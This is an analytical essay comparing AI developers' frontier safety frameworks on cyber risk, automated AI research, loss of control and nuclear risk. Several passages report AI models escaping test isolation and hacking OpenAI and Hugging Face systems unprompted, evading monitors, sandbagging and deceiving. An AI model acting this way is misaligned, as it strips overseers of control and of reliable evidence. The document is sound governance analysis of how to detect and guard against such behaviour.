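| Google DeepMind | Domain with one critical level | Early research suggests it is among the likeliest sources of significant or severe harm |
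| Meta | Domain with three outcomes that can make a model high-risk or critical | Meets Meta's four tests, with no published reasoning for each outcome |
| Amazon | Domain with one threshold | None specific to cyberattacks |
| Microsoft | Domain with ratings from low to critical | Could emerge in the short to medium term and threaten security on a large scale |
| xAI | Domain with risk tiers but no published figures | Analysis that followed the EU Code |
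| Anthropic, version 2 | Under investigation, no threshold | Threshold and safeguards unclear; stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Not listed | None |

OpenAI's worry about its own safeguards soon looked realistic. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from four developers, including OpenAI, gained access to outside systems during security tests. Most of the models got in by basic means.

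In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic justified strict safeguards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons partly because it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It was less sure about cyberattacks, because defenders could use the same skills.

Google DeepMind makes a similar point about defence, but keeps the threshold and uses the point only to recommend a lower level of security for the model's weights. This seems the better use of the argument, because doubt about how strong the response should be is a weak reason to have no threshold. Anthropic could not do the same as easily, since crossing a threshold in its old policy automatically required a demanding set of safeguards.

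The evidence on defence is mixed so far. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably grow. But the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a speech that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

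Anthropic dropped its list before most of this evidence existed. Version 3.4 of its policy has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic handles the legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. Its remaining duties on cyber risk therefore come from California's lawmakers and the drafters of the EU's Code rather than from its own list of priorities.

### Could a cyberattack be severe enough?

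OpenAI counts a risk as severe only if it could harm thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Its framework describes one way a cyberattack could reach each threshold.

At the High level, a model removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. No single attack needs to be a catastrophe. If AI enabled 100,000 extra attacks a year, each costing its victim $500,000, the losses would total $50 billion a year, or $200 billion over four years. At the Critical level, one person with a model could cause a catastrophe directly, for example by breaking into military or industrial systems.

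The High route may fail OpenAI's timing test, because losses that build up over four years are not immediately severe and companies could improve their defences in the meantime. The hypothetical investment fraud probably fails for much the same reason. An attack that disables a power grid or a chemical plant passes the test far more easily. Since one qualifying threat model is enough to include a whole category, the Critical route can justify tracking cyberattacks even if the High route fails.

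Other definitions of severe harm also treat the two routes differently. California's law counts only the damage from a single incident, so it would not cover the 100,000 separate attacks in the example. Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, which may be why it leaves out cyberattacks, though the company has not given this reason. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question for its members whether to count many novices' attacks together or look for one very large attack.

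No attack using AI is known to have come close to OpenAI's figures. But the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could kill people, though they would not necessarily do so.

### What would have to be new?

Criminals and governments have attacked computers for decades, so cyberattacks can be net new only if AI changes something about them. The companies' thresholds emphasise different kinds of novelty:

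- Scale: OpenAI's High threshold concerns existing types of attack in much larger numbers.
- Actor: Amazon asks whether a moderately skilled person could discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation.
- Cost: Meta's fraud outcome requires AI to run the operation for significantly less than the black-market price.
- Kind: OpenAI's Critical threshold includes "novel strategies" that a model devises and carries out from a high-level goal.

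OpenAI's Critical level is partly about who can attack. Expert teams already find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, and invent new ways to use them. OpenAI considers such operations the most serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". A model at the Critical level would make them less scarce by giving anyone who controlled it abilities that only a few teams have now.

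In November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A framework that covered only new kinds of attack would have missed this change, but OpenAI's High threshold describes it fairly well.

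The forum's members agree most on two danger signs: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and one that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Most of their frameworks include little about how models might help highly skilled, well-funded groups. The forum acknowledges that such groups may be able to do the most harm, although they may gain less from a model at first.

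### How Astra reached the Critical level

Models' cyber skills improved faster in 2026 than the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, had predicted. The institute measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Also in February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

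Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came next. The AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defences, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations. OpenAI also listed stricter controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but does not explain how detailed the specification must be, so the list may have been enough to meet this requirement.

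On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, which it had previously applied as a precaution. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's evidence mainly concerned the first condition. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can develop working attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. On that test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system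 and turned them into working attacks.

Two products are a small sample for a condition that requires "many" critical systems. In an outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group. The rating therefore doesn't mean that Astra can break into any system, and the published definition doesn't require that.

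OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release when it confirmed the rating. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some attempts still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also relies on separate filters and account monitoring. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and it planned to give defenders wider access later.

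### The test of December 2026

The AI Security Institute's newest simulated network, Zero Energy, imitates the systems of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it, and deliberately left no weak route for a model to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in during every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

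| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the institute's five months, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute spent that time building the test, not passing it. Showing that the attack was net new in cost would require knowing what a human team would charge for the same job.

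Some conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they still had no login details. The lack of internet access made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

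The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the condition about novel attacks from a high-level goal. The results complement OpenAI's evidence from September, which was mostly about finding flaws. The setup error matters most for this condition, because it requires an end-to-end attack and the models began partly inside the network. The institute plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next version. The lack of defenders matters less for the rating, since OpenAI's definition does not require a model to avoid detection, but it matters a great deal for predicting damage to a real company.

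### Would a missing threshold have changed anything?

OpenAI's threshold seems to have affected the company's actions. In its August announcement, OpenAI presented the new controls as the response its framework called for, and it later said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber concerns.

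Not all of OpenAI's caution came from the threshold. The company had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The threshold may have affected the public announcement and the extra controls on Astra, a model not involved in the breach, more than it affected the pause.

Anthropic is a rough comparison, because its policy had no cyber threshold when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June 2026. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Anthropic had written in its policy in 2025 that it was considering phased releases and tiered access for models with advanced cyber skills. Its caution with Mythos resembled that approach, although it had removed the passage four months before the release.

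A developer can evidently restrict a dangerous model without a formal threshold. Adding a cyber threshold to Anthropic's current policy might also change fairly little, since the strictest measures there are recommendations to the whole industry. But Anthropic could have released Mythos with fewer restrictions without breaking any promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders also have less to check. The AI Security Institute could compare Astra's results with a definition that OpenAI had published more than a year earlier, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold for judging Mythos.

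Google DeepMind's framework gives an earlier warning by setting an alert threshold for cyberattacks below the critical level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. The company still had to assess the model further and plan a response, which it would not have had to do if the framework had no cyber threshold.

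None of these thresholds would have done much to prevent the rise in attacks that autumn. The NCSC attributed it largely to hacking software that attackers combined with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. A threshold at OpenAI or Anthropic has no effect on an open model that someone else has released. The large developers can do more about the resellers, by checking who uses their models and closing suspicious accounts.

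## Autonomy, AI self-improvement and loss of control

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got past the controls isolating them during a test of their cyber skills with reduced safeguards. The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although no one had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

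Most cyber thresholds describe what an attacker could do with a model. Developers disagree about how to cover harm that a model might do without an attacker, and they divide the subject in different ways. It has four main parts:

- Automated AI research, or self-improvement: a model does the work of developing AI, or greatly speeds it up.
- Long-range autonomy: a model carries out a long series of actions without human direction.
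- Self-replication: a model copies itself to other computers and obtains the resources to keep the copies running.
- Acting against oversight: a model deceives the people or systems supervising it, hides its abilities or sabotages safeguards.

Any of these could contribute to loss of control, but a model can have one without the others. For example, a model could double the pace of AI research and still do exactly what its operators want, while a model that is mediocre at research could still deceive them.

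In the table below, "none" means that a framework has no separate entry for the subject.

| Framework | Automated AI research | Long-range autonomy | Self-replication | Acting against oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tracked Category | Research Category | Research Category | Two Research Categories |
| Google DeepMind | Two critical levels | None | Removed in version 2.0 | One tracked level |
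| Anthropic | Threshold | Part of the sabotage threshold | None | Sabotage threshold |
| Meta | Scenario within loss of control | None | Emerging risk | Loss of control domain |
| Microsoft | Within the autonomy domain | Autonomy domain | None | Loss of control domain, without thresholds |
| xAI | None | None | None | Loss of control domain |
| Amazon | Threshold | None | None | None |

### How OpenAI split model autonomy

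OpenAI split its model autonomy category in version 2. It made self-improvement a Tracked Category because it saw a distinct risk of "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" and because it measures self-improvement with different evaluations. It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the research list because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature", though it thinks they could qualify as Tracked Categories later.

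If the category had not been split, self-improvement alone would have kept the other two risks on the main list, because a whole category qualifies when any one of its risks does.

OpenAI's five tests do not include having a mature threat model. Plausibility requires only a causal pathway to severe harm, and OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication nearly describes one. Autonomous replication more likely fails on measurability, because OpenAI can hardly design an evaluation that closely tracks the harm without a detailed account of how it would happen.

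OpenAI may have made that account harder to write by defining the category to exclude any harm for which the model also uses capabilities from a Tracked Category. A model that broke into servers to copy itself would be using cyber skills, so the case would belong under cybersecurity. The category would still cover a model that spread by other means, such as renting servers with the proceeds of fraud. Long-range autonomy depends even more on the other categories, because OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

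### Self-improvement and the five tests

OpenAI calls self-improvement a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk" but does not explain how the category passes the other two tests, severity and measurability.

OpenAI is concerned that AI self-improvement could cause new capabilities and risks to emerge faster than the company can identify and manage them, including risks to human control of the AI. Faster research does not injure anyone by itself, but it could lead to thousands of deaths from another danger, such as a biological weapon that a model had suddenly become able to design. This is a reasonable basis for calling the risk severe. However, the same argument applies to sandbagging, in which a model underperforms in safety tests, because sandbagging also lets other dangers go unnoticed. OpenAI keeps some capabilities on its research list precisely because they do no direct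 harm, and it does not explain why self-improvement is different.

On measurability, OpenAI says only that it has distinct evaluations for self-improvement, which doesn't show that they closely track severe harm. The thresholds are at least fairly concrete. A model reaches the High threshold if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers had in 2024.

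OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At OpenAI's example pace of four weeks per generation, three months would produce about three new generations before the lagging indicator was met. Any earlier warning would have to come from the leading indicator, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman".

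OpenAI intends the High level as a warning. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level. But unless the model also has long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires only stronger security controls at the High level, even though a model that did much of OpenAI's research would have many opportunities to interfere with that research.

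*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, welcomes the new attention to misalignment during internal use, since the old framework had only one sentence on alignment. But the post calls the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate and objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that they work.

### Five thresholds for automated research

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
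|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An assistant for every researcher | Superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 rate |
| Google DeepMind | AI use has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates | Full automation of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |
| Anthropic | None | Replacement of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the rate of progress |
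| Microsoft | Several days of general work without help | Full automation of AI research at a fraction of the labour cost |
| Amazon | None | Full automation of the creation of models that will pose severe risk |

A company whose rate of progress had doubled because of AI would meet Anthropic's threshold but could be far from OpenAI's Critical level. Because gains compound, doubling the rate more than doubles a year's gain. In an example from Anthropic, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, and the gain would be 81-fold.

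These thresholds partly measure a company's research as a whole, not just a model. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so someone who stole one model's weights would get only part of the benefit. It also uses its own rate of progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. That evidence wouldn't work for misuse such as weapons or hacking, where outsiders may try much harder than its testers to draw out a dangerous ability.

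Anthropic's threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic disclosed in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

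Anthropic may have reached this conclusion almost four months late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

The basis for the determination also affects whether a Risk Report needs outside review. A report that covers a model past the threshold may need it, but a determination about future models does not clearly trigger the requirement. METR had nonetheless already reviewed this part of the August report.

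OpenAI's High level sounds easier to reach than a doubling of progress, yet OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below it in September. The companies' research may differ, but OpenAI was also rating a single model, whereas Anthropic was judging its own overall direction.

### One domain or two

Google DeepMind gave no reason for merging automated research with misalignment in version 3.1, but its framework describes how they are connected. Under the framework, strong research abilities could "reduce society’s overall ability to manage AI risks" by several routes, including misalignment and misuse. In the company's tiered scheme, misalignment risks may begin once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. They may become severe once models greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

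A practical advantage of the merger is that a model that reaches one of Google DeepMind's research thresholds needs a safety case that addresses misalignment, whereas reaching High self-improvement at OpenAI does not by itself require safeguards against misalignment. But both critical levels in the combined domain concern AI research, so a very deceptive model with little research ability could reach only the lower, tracked level, however much damage it might do elsewhere.

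That tracked level is also hard to apply. The GovAI analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the level's definition "notably vague" and notes that it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. The analyst thinks this is arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for automated research and sabotage, so it can cover a model that is trusted with sensitive work but is not an outstanding researcher. It recommends that the industry keep the same kinds of protection against sabotage once a model crosses the research threshold, but hold them to a higher standard. This is because AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, and could have tampered with the evidence.

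Microsoft's autonomy domain has thresholds for how much expert work a model can do alone, but the company has none yet for loss of control. xAI, which follows the EU Code's list of risks, has a domain for loss of control but none for automated research.

xAI's view that many loss-of-control scenarios depend on hacking skills is similar to OpenAI's treatment of self-replication. Both companies rely on their cyber domain to catch part of the risk.

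### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Companies wrote most of their criteria with misuse in mind. If millions of people can use a model, some will want to do harm, so the main question is whether the model could help them. A model acting on its own does harm only if it is able to, is inclined to, and gets past the safeguards. OpenAI's measurability test requires only "capability evaluations", which measure whether a model is able to do harm but not whether it is inclined to.

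Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a model could carry out serious sabotage, a 2% chance that such a model would try, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall probability is 0.2%. If the chance that the model would try is actually 10%, the overall probability is 1%. The result therefore depends heavily on the model's inclinations, which may be the hardest part to measure. The better a model is at deception, the less its good behaviour in tests reveals about its inclinations.

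Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes a similar case. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behaviour without anyone knowing. If one were, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm, so its case rests mainly on the first two claims. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is reassuring only to readers who already trust Claude.

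Under its release rules, Google DeepMind can accept a model that reaches the stealth level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies needed to cause significant harm. The rules make no such exception for misuse.

When Google assesses safeguards against misuse, it may also take rivals' less protected models into account. The corresponding passage on research and misalignment refers to the model's tendencies instead. This makes sense, because a rival's careless release doesn't make Google's model less likely to sabotage Google's work.

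OpenAI has begun to deal with its models' tendencies separately from its Preparedness Framework. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. OpenAI published it with six reports on behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Such reports help other developers learn what to look for, but they come after the behaviour, whereas a threshold is supposed to prompt safeguards beforehand.

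### Harm before release

Misuse usually does harm after a company releases a model or someone steals it, but a misaligned model can do harm while the company is still using or testing it. Google DeepMind therefore requires a risk assessment before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. It does not require the assessment to find the risk acceptable before development continues, so a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach might not be covered.

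OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some internal agents, but this did not ensure that the company was monitoring the model that escaped. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The company had used that estimate to decide how closely to monitor the model. It now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

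OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. The company says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. Under such a rule, developers would need a safety argument for a training run even if nobody had yet found a dangerous capability. The choice of risk domains would then matter less, though developers would still have to decide which dangers the argument should address.

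### Abilities that weaken other safeguards

Some abilities are dangerous mainly because they make protections less reliable. These include sandbagging, deception, awareness of being tested, and collusion with the models that oversee a system. None of them kills anyone directly, so criteria based on a path from one capability to severe harm can easily miss them.

Google DeepMind has a stealth level, and Anthropic's sabotage threshold includes a capacity for "subterfuge". Both companies attach more definite duties to these abilities than OpenAI does through its research list. Google DeepMind requires periodic assessments of the misalignment risk from any model that reaches the stealth level, including the risk from internal use.

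Companies could still reasonably keep such abilities off the main list, because they may work better as conditions on other tests than as separate risks. For example, before relying on a low score in biology, a company could require evidence that the model had not deliberately performed badly. OpenAI lists something close to this for sandbagging, but only as a "potential response". Requiring such evidence in every capability report would be a stronger protection.

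### Loss of control in OpenAI's regulatory document

In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI has a single loss-of-control category, matching the one in the EU's Code. It names misalignment, deception and self-improvement as possible sources of the risk, and sets three tiers:

| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to avoid oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
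| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades detection across a variety of evaluation methods |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

The tiers combine abilities that the Preparedness Framework puts in separate Research Categories, because a model is more dangerous if it can both work alone and escape notice. However, OpenAI does not explain how to rate a model that is more advanced in one ability than the other. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could be hard to place. In OpenAI's tests, it could underperform when instructed to, which is one of the examples for Tier 1, and it sometimes got past monitors during assigned sabotage tasks, which is closer to Tier 2.

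OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement" and says they may change substantially. However, none of the three tiers mentions AI research or gives a rate of progress. The self-improvement exception probably refers to the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has used since April 2025, but the regulatory document does not repeat them.

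## Measurability as a condition for tracking, with nuclear risk as the test case

Autonomous replication is probably a Research Category because OpenAI could not yet measure it well. Nuclear risk is a better case for judging that kind of exclusion, because a nuclear weapon clearly could kill thousands of people at once. OpenAI tracked nuclear risk from December 2023 until April 2025, then made it a Research Category, largely because it was hard to measure.

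### Which developers require it

Among the developers that explain their choices, only OpenAI has a separate test for measurability. Meta has a similar requirement, that someone can simulate the scenario, but it is easier to meet because simulating one stage on the way to a catastrophe can be enough. OpenAI wants evaluations that closely track the potential for the severe harm itself.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon do not require a risk to be measurable before they track it. Google DeepMind and Microsoft list manipulation even though tests for it are immature. Anthropic's old standard for formal thresholds worked somewhat like a measurability test, but the current version of its policy has no such rule. Anthropic says there that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

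### The argument for the condition

OpenAI does not defend the condition explicitly, but the way its framework operates suggests an argument:

1. Safeguards become mandatory when a model reaches a capability threshold.
2. OpenAI can tell that a model has reached a threshold only by testing it.
3. For some risks, nobody can build a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm.
4. A threshold for such a risk would therefore never make a safeguard mandatory, so tracking the risk would achieve nothing.

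OpenAI's procedure largely fits the first two premises. Before deployment, OpenAI runs every covered model through "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests with cutoffs set in advance. If the scores stay below the cutoffs, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical. If the group wants more evidence, it can request a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or probing by human experts. If a category had no automated tests, the group would have no scores to start from.

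Tracking a risk without good tests could also mislead people. OpenAI would have to publish a rating, and readers would take "below High" as reassurance even if the company had little basis for that rating.

However, the second premise is too strong. OpenAI's final decision about a threshold is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and a deep dive can consist of consulting experts. Experts might have good reason to think a model is dangerous before anyone has written a test with a cutoff.

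The first premise has exceptions too, because a company can protect against a risk it cannot test for by using a cruder trigger. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it requires extra safeguards during development for a model it forecasts will become Critical. A model's general ability also triggers the monitoring that OpenAI now requires during reinforcement learning, so the company does not need a separate test for each danger the monitoring might catch.

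### Large risks without good tests

The main objection to the condition is that one cannot infer a risk's size from how easy it is to measure. If one risk were expected to cause 1,000 deaths and had a good test, while another were expected to cause 10,000 deaths and had no test, OpenAI would track only the smaller risk under its rule.

A defender could reply that the amount of harm prevented by tracking a risk matters more than the risk's size. If tracking would save 500 lives by halving the smaller risk but would do nothing about the larger one, the rule would select the right risk. But if crude precautions reduced the larger risk by just 10%, they would save 1,000 lives. The condition makes sense only if a company can do very little about a risk until it has a good test, which seems too pessimistic for many risks.

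A company also has some control over what it can measure. If it funds biology tests and neglects nuclear ones, biological risk will look measurable while nuclear risk will not. OpenAI's wording provides some protection because it does not require the evaluations to exist yet. Still, a company that wanted to track few risks would have little reason to develop the missing evaluations quickly.

Another reply is that OpenAI already acts on uncertain evidence, as it did when it tightened the controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

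This practice helps with risks whose tests are imperfect, but not with a risk that has no test, because the company could never rule out the danger and would have to treat even its weakest model as dangerous. It also requires a threshold, which Research Categories lack.

However, a company that acts on "cannot rule out" can use a less informative test than OpenAI's criterion requires. It needs a test on which a low score is good evidence of safety, even if a high score is hard to interpret. OpenAI could track more risks if it accepted such tests, but it would get more false alarms as models improved, as roughly happened to Anthropic when its models began to pass its quick biology tests.

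### OpenAI's case against tracking nuclear risk

OpenAI notes that basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but says that the knowledge needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. It adds that a builder would need fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb), specialised equipment and ballistics. Each of these obstacles can support an argument about measurement or one about plausibility:

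| Obstacle | Argument about measurement | Argument about plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Testers without clearance cannot write the right questions or check the answers | A model has probably not learned the information, so it can help less |
| Fissile material and equipment | Nobody can run a realistic trial | Advice from a model does not remove the main obstacle |
| Legal controls | A full study needs the government's cooperation | The controls may stop a builder whatever the model says |

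OpenAI draws only the conclusion about measurement, writing that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". That is probably true, but OpenAI does not fully study biological weapons development either, and it tracks that risk using indirect tests. OpenAI does not address whether a partial test of nuclear knowledge would be much less informative than those tests.

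The obstacles count more against plausibility when the builder is a small group. A terrorist cell without fissile material cannot make a nuclear bomb, however good the advice it gets, but a government that already has the material might benefit from help with the remaining steps. OpenAI's definition of the Research Category includes significantly accelerating the development of a nuclear threat, which fits a state better than a cell. One such pathway for a state should be enough to pass OpenAI's plausibility test.

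Nuclear weapons easily pass the tests on severity and timing. They can also pass the net new test if the description specifies a builder who could not have succeeded without frontier AI. Measurability is the only one of the five tests they seem likely to fail.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material, for example with ordinary explosives. It causes no nuclear explosion, so it does not need fissile material or a secret bomb design. Most of the obstacles OpenAI describes therefore do not apply to it, and OpenAI gives no separate explanation for leaving it off the main list.

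OpenAI considers nuclear risks likely to be "of substantially greater severity" than radiological risks and plans to research them first. Radiological weapons may therefore fail the severity test, since an attack could contaminate part of a city without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. If that is OpenAI's view, better measurement would help it track nuclear risk but would not be enough to make radiological risk qualify for tracking.

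OpenAI had tested for radiological and nuclear risks before it changed the list. According to the system card for its o1 model, nine specialists in these topics questioned a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the specialists, and the company screened them for relevant experience in government and industry. OpenAI trained them on the risk levels in its first framework before they began. This was a serious attempt to measure the risks, although specialists working outside a classified setting could not discuss or use everything that might matter.

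Open testing can still show when a model mostly repeats public information, as Google DeepMind found when it compared Gemini 3 Pro's nuclear answers with the web. If a later model went beyond that information, testers without clearance might be unable to tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake. Open testing could therefore support a rule that applies when developers "cannot rule out" a risk, but it could not establish how dangerous a very capable model was.

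### Waiting on the research list

The Research Category is OpenAI's response to the concern that it neglects risks it cannot measure. OpenAI promised to work with US national security officials on how to assess nuclear risk. It also trains its models not to help with high-risk questions about building weapons, and tests how well they refuse. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new list of Research Categories.

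The list has no deadline, though, and OpenAI does not say what a test for nuclear risk would have to achieve before it started tracking the risk. Thirteen months after the change, OpenAI repeated its reasons almost word for word in its regulatory document and again promised further research. That document includes nuclear and radiological weapons under CBRN because the law does, but it says that OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. OpenAI may have made progress on classified work that it cannot publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is working on the category.

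### Anthropic's tests with the US government

Anthropic found a way to test nuclear knowledge in a classified setting. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported in November that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April. NNSA experts tried to get the model to reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to continue until February 2025 with a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

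OpenAI moved nuclear risk to its research list two months after that date. By then, anyone in the industry could have known that the government was willing to test a private company's model. OpenAI's measurability condition requires that it be able to construct or adopt good evaluations, and for nuclear risk that depends partly on whether it can get similar government help.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Since the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' data, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic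 developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they used more than 300.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it mislabelled the other 5.2% as benign. These percentages imply that about three quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves roughly 80 benign ones if the total was about 300. The absence of false alarms among 80 prompts is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of up to almost 4%.

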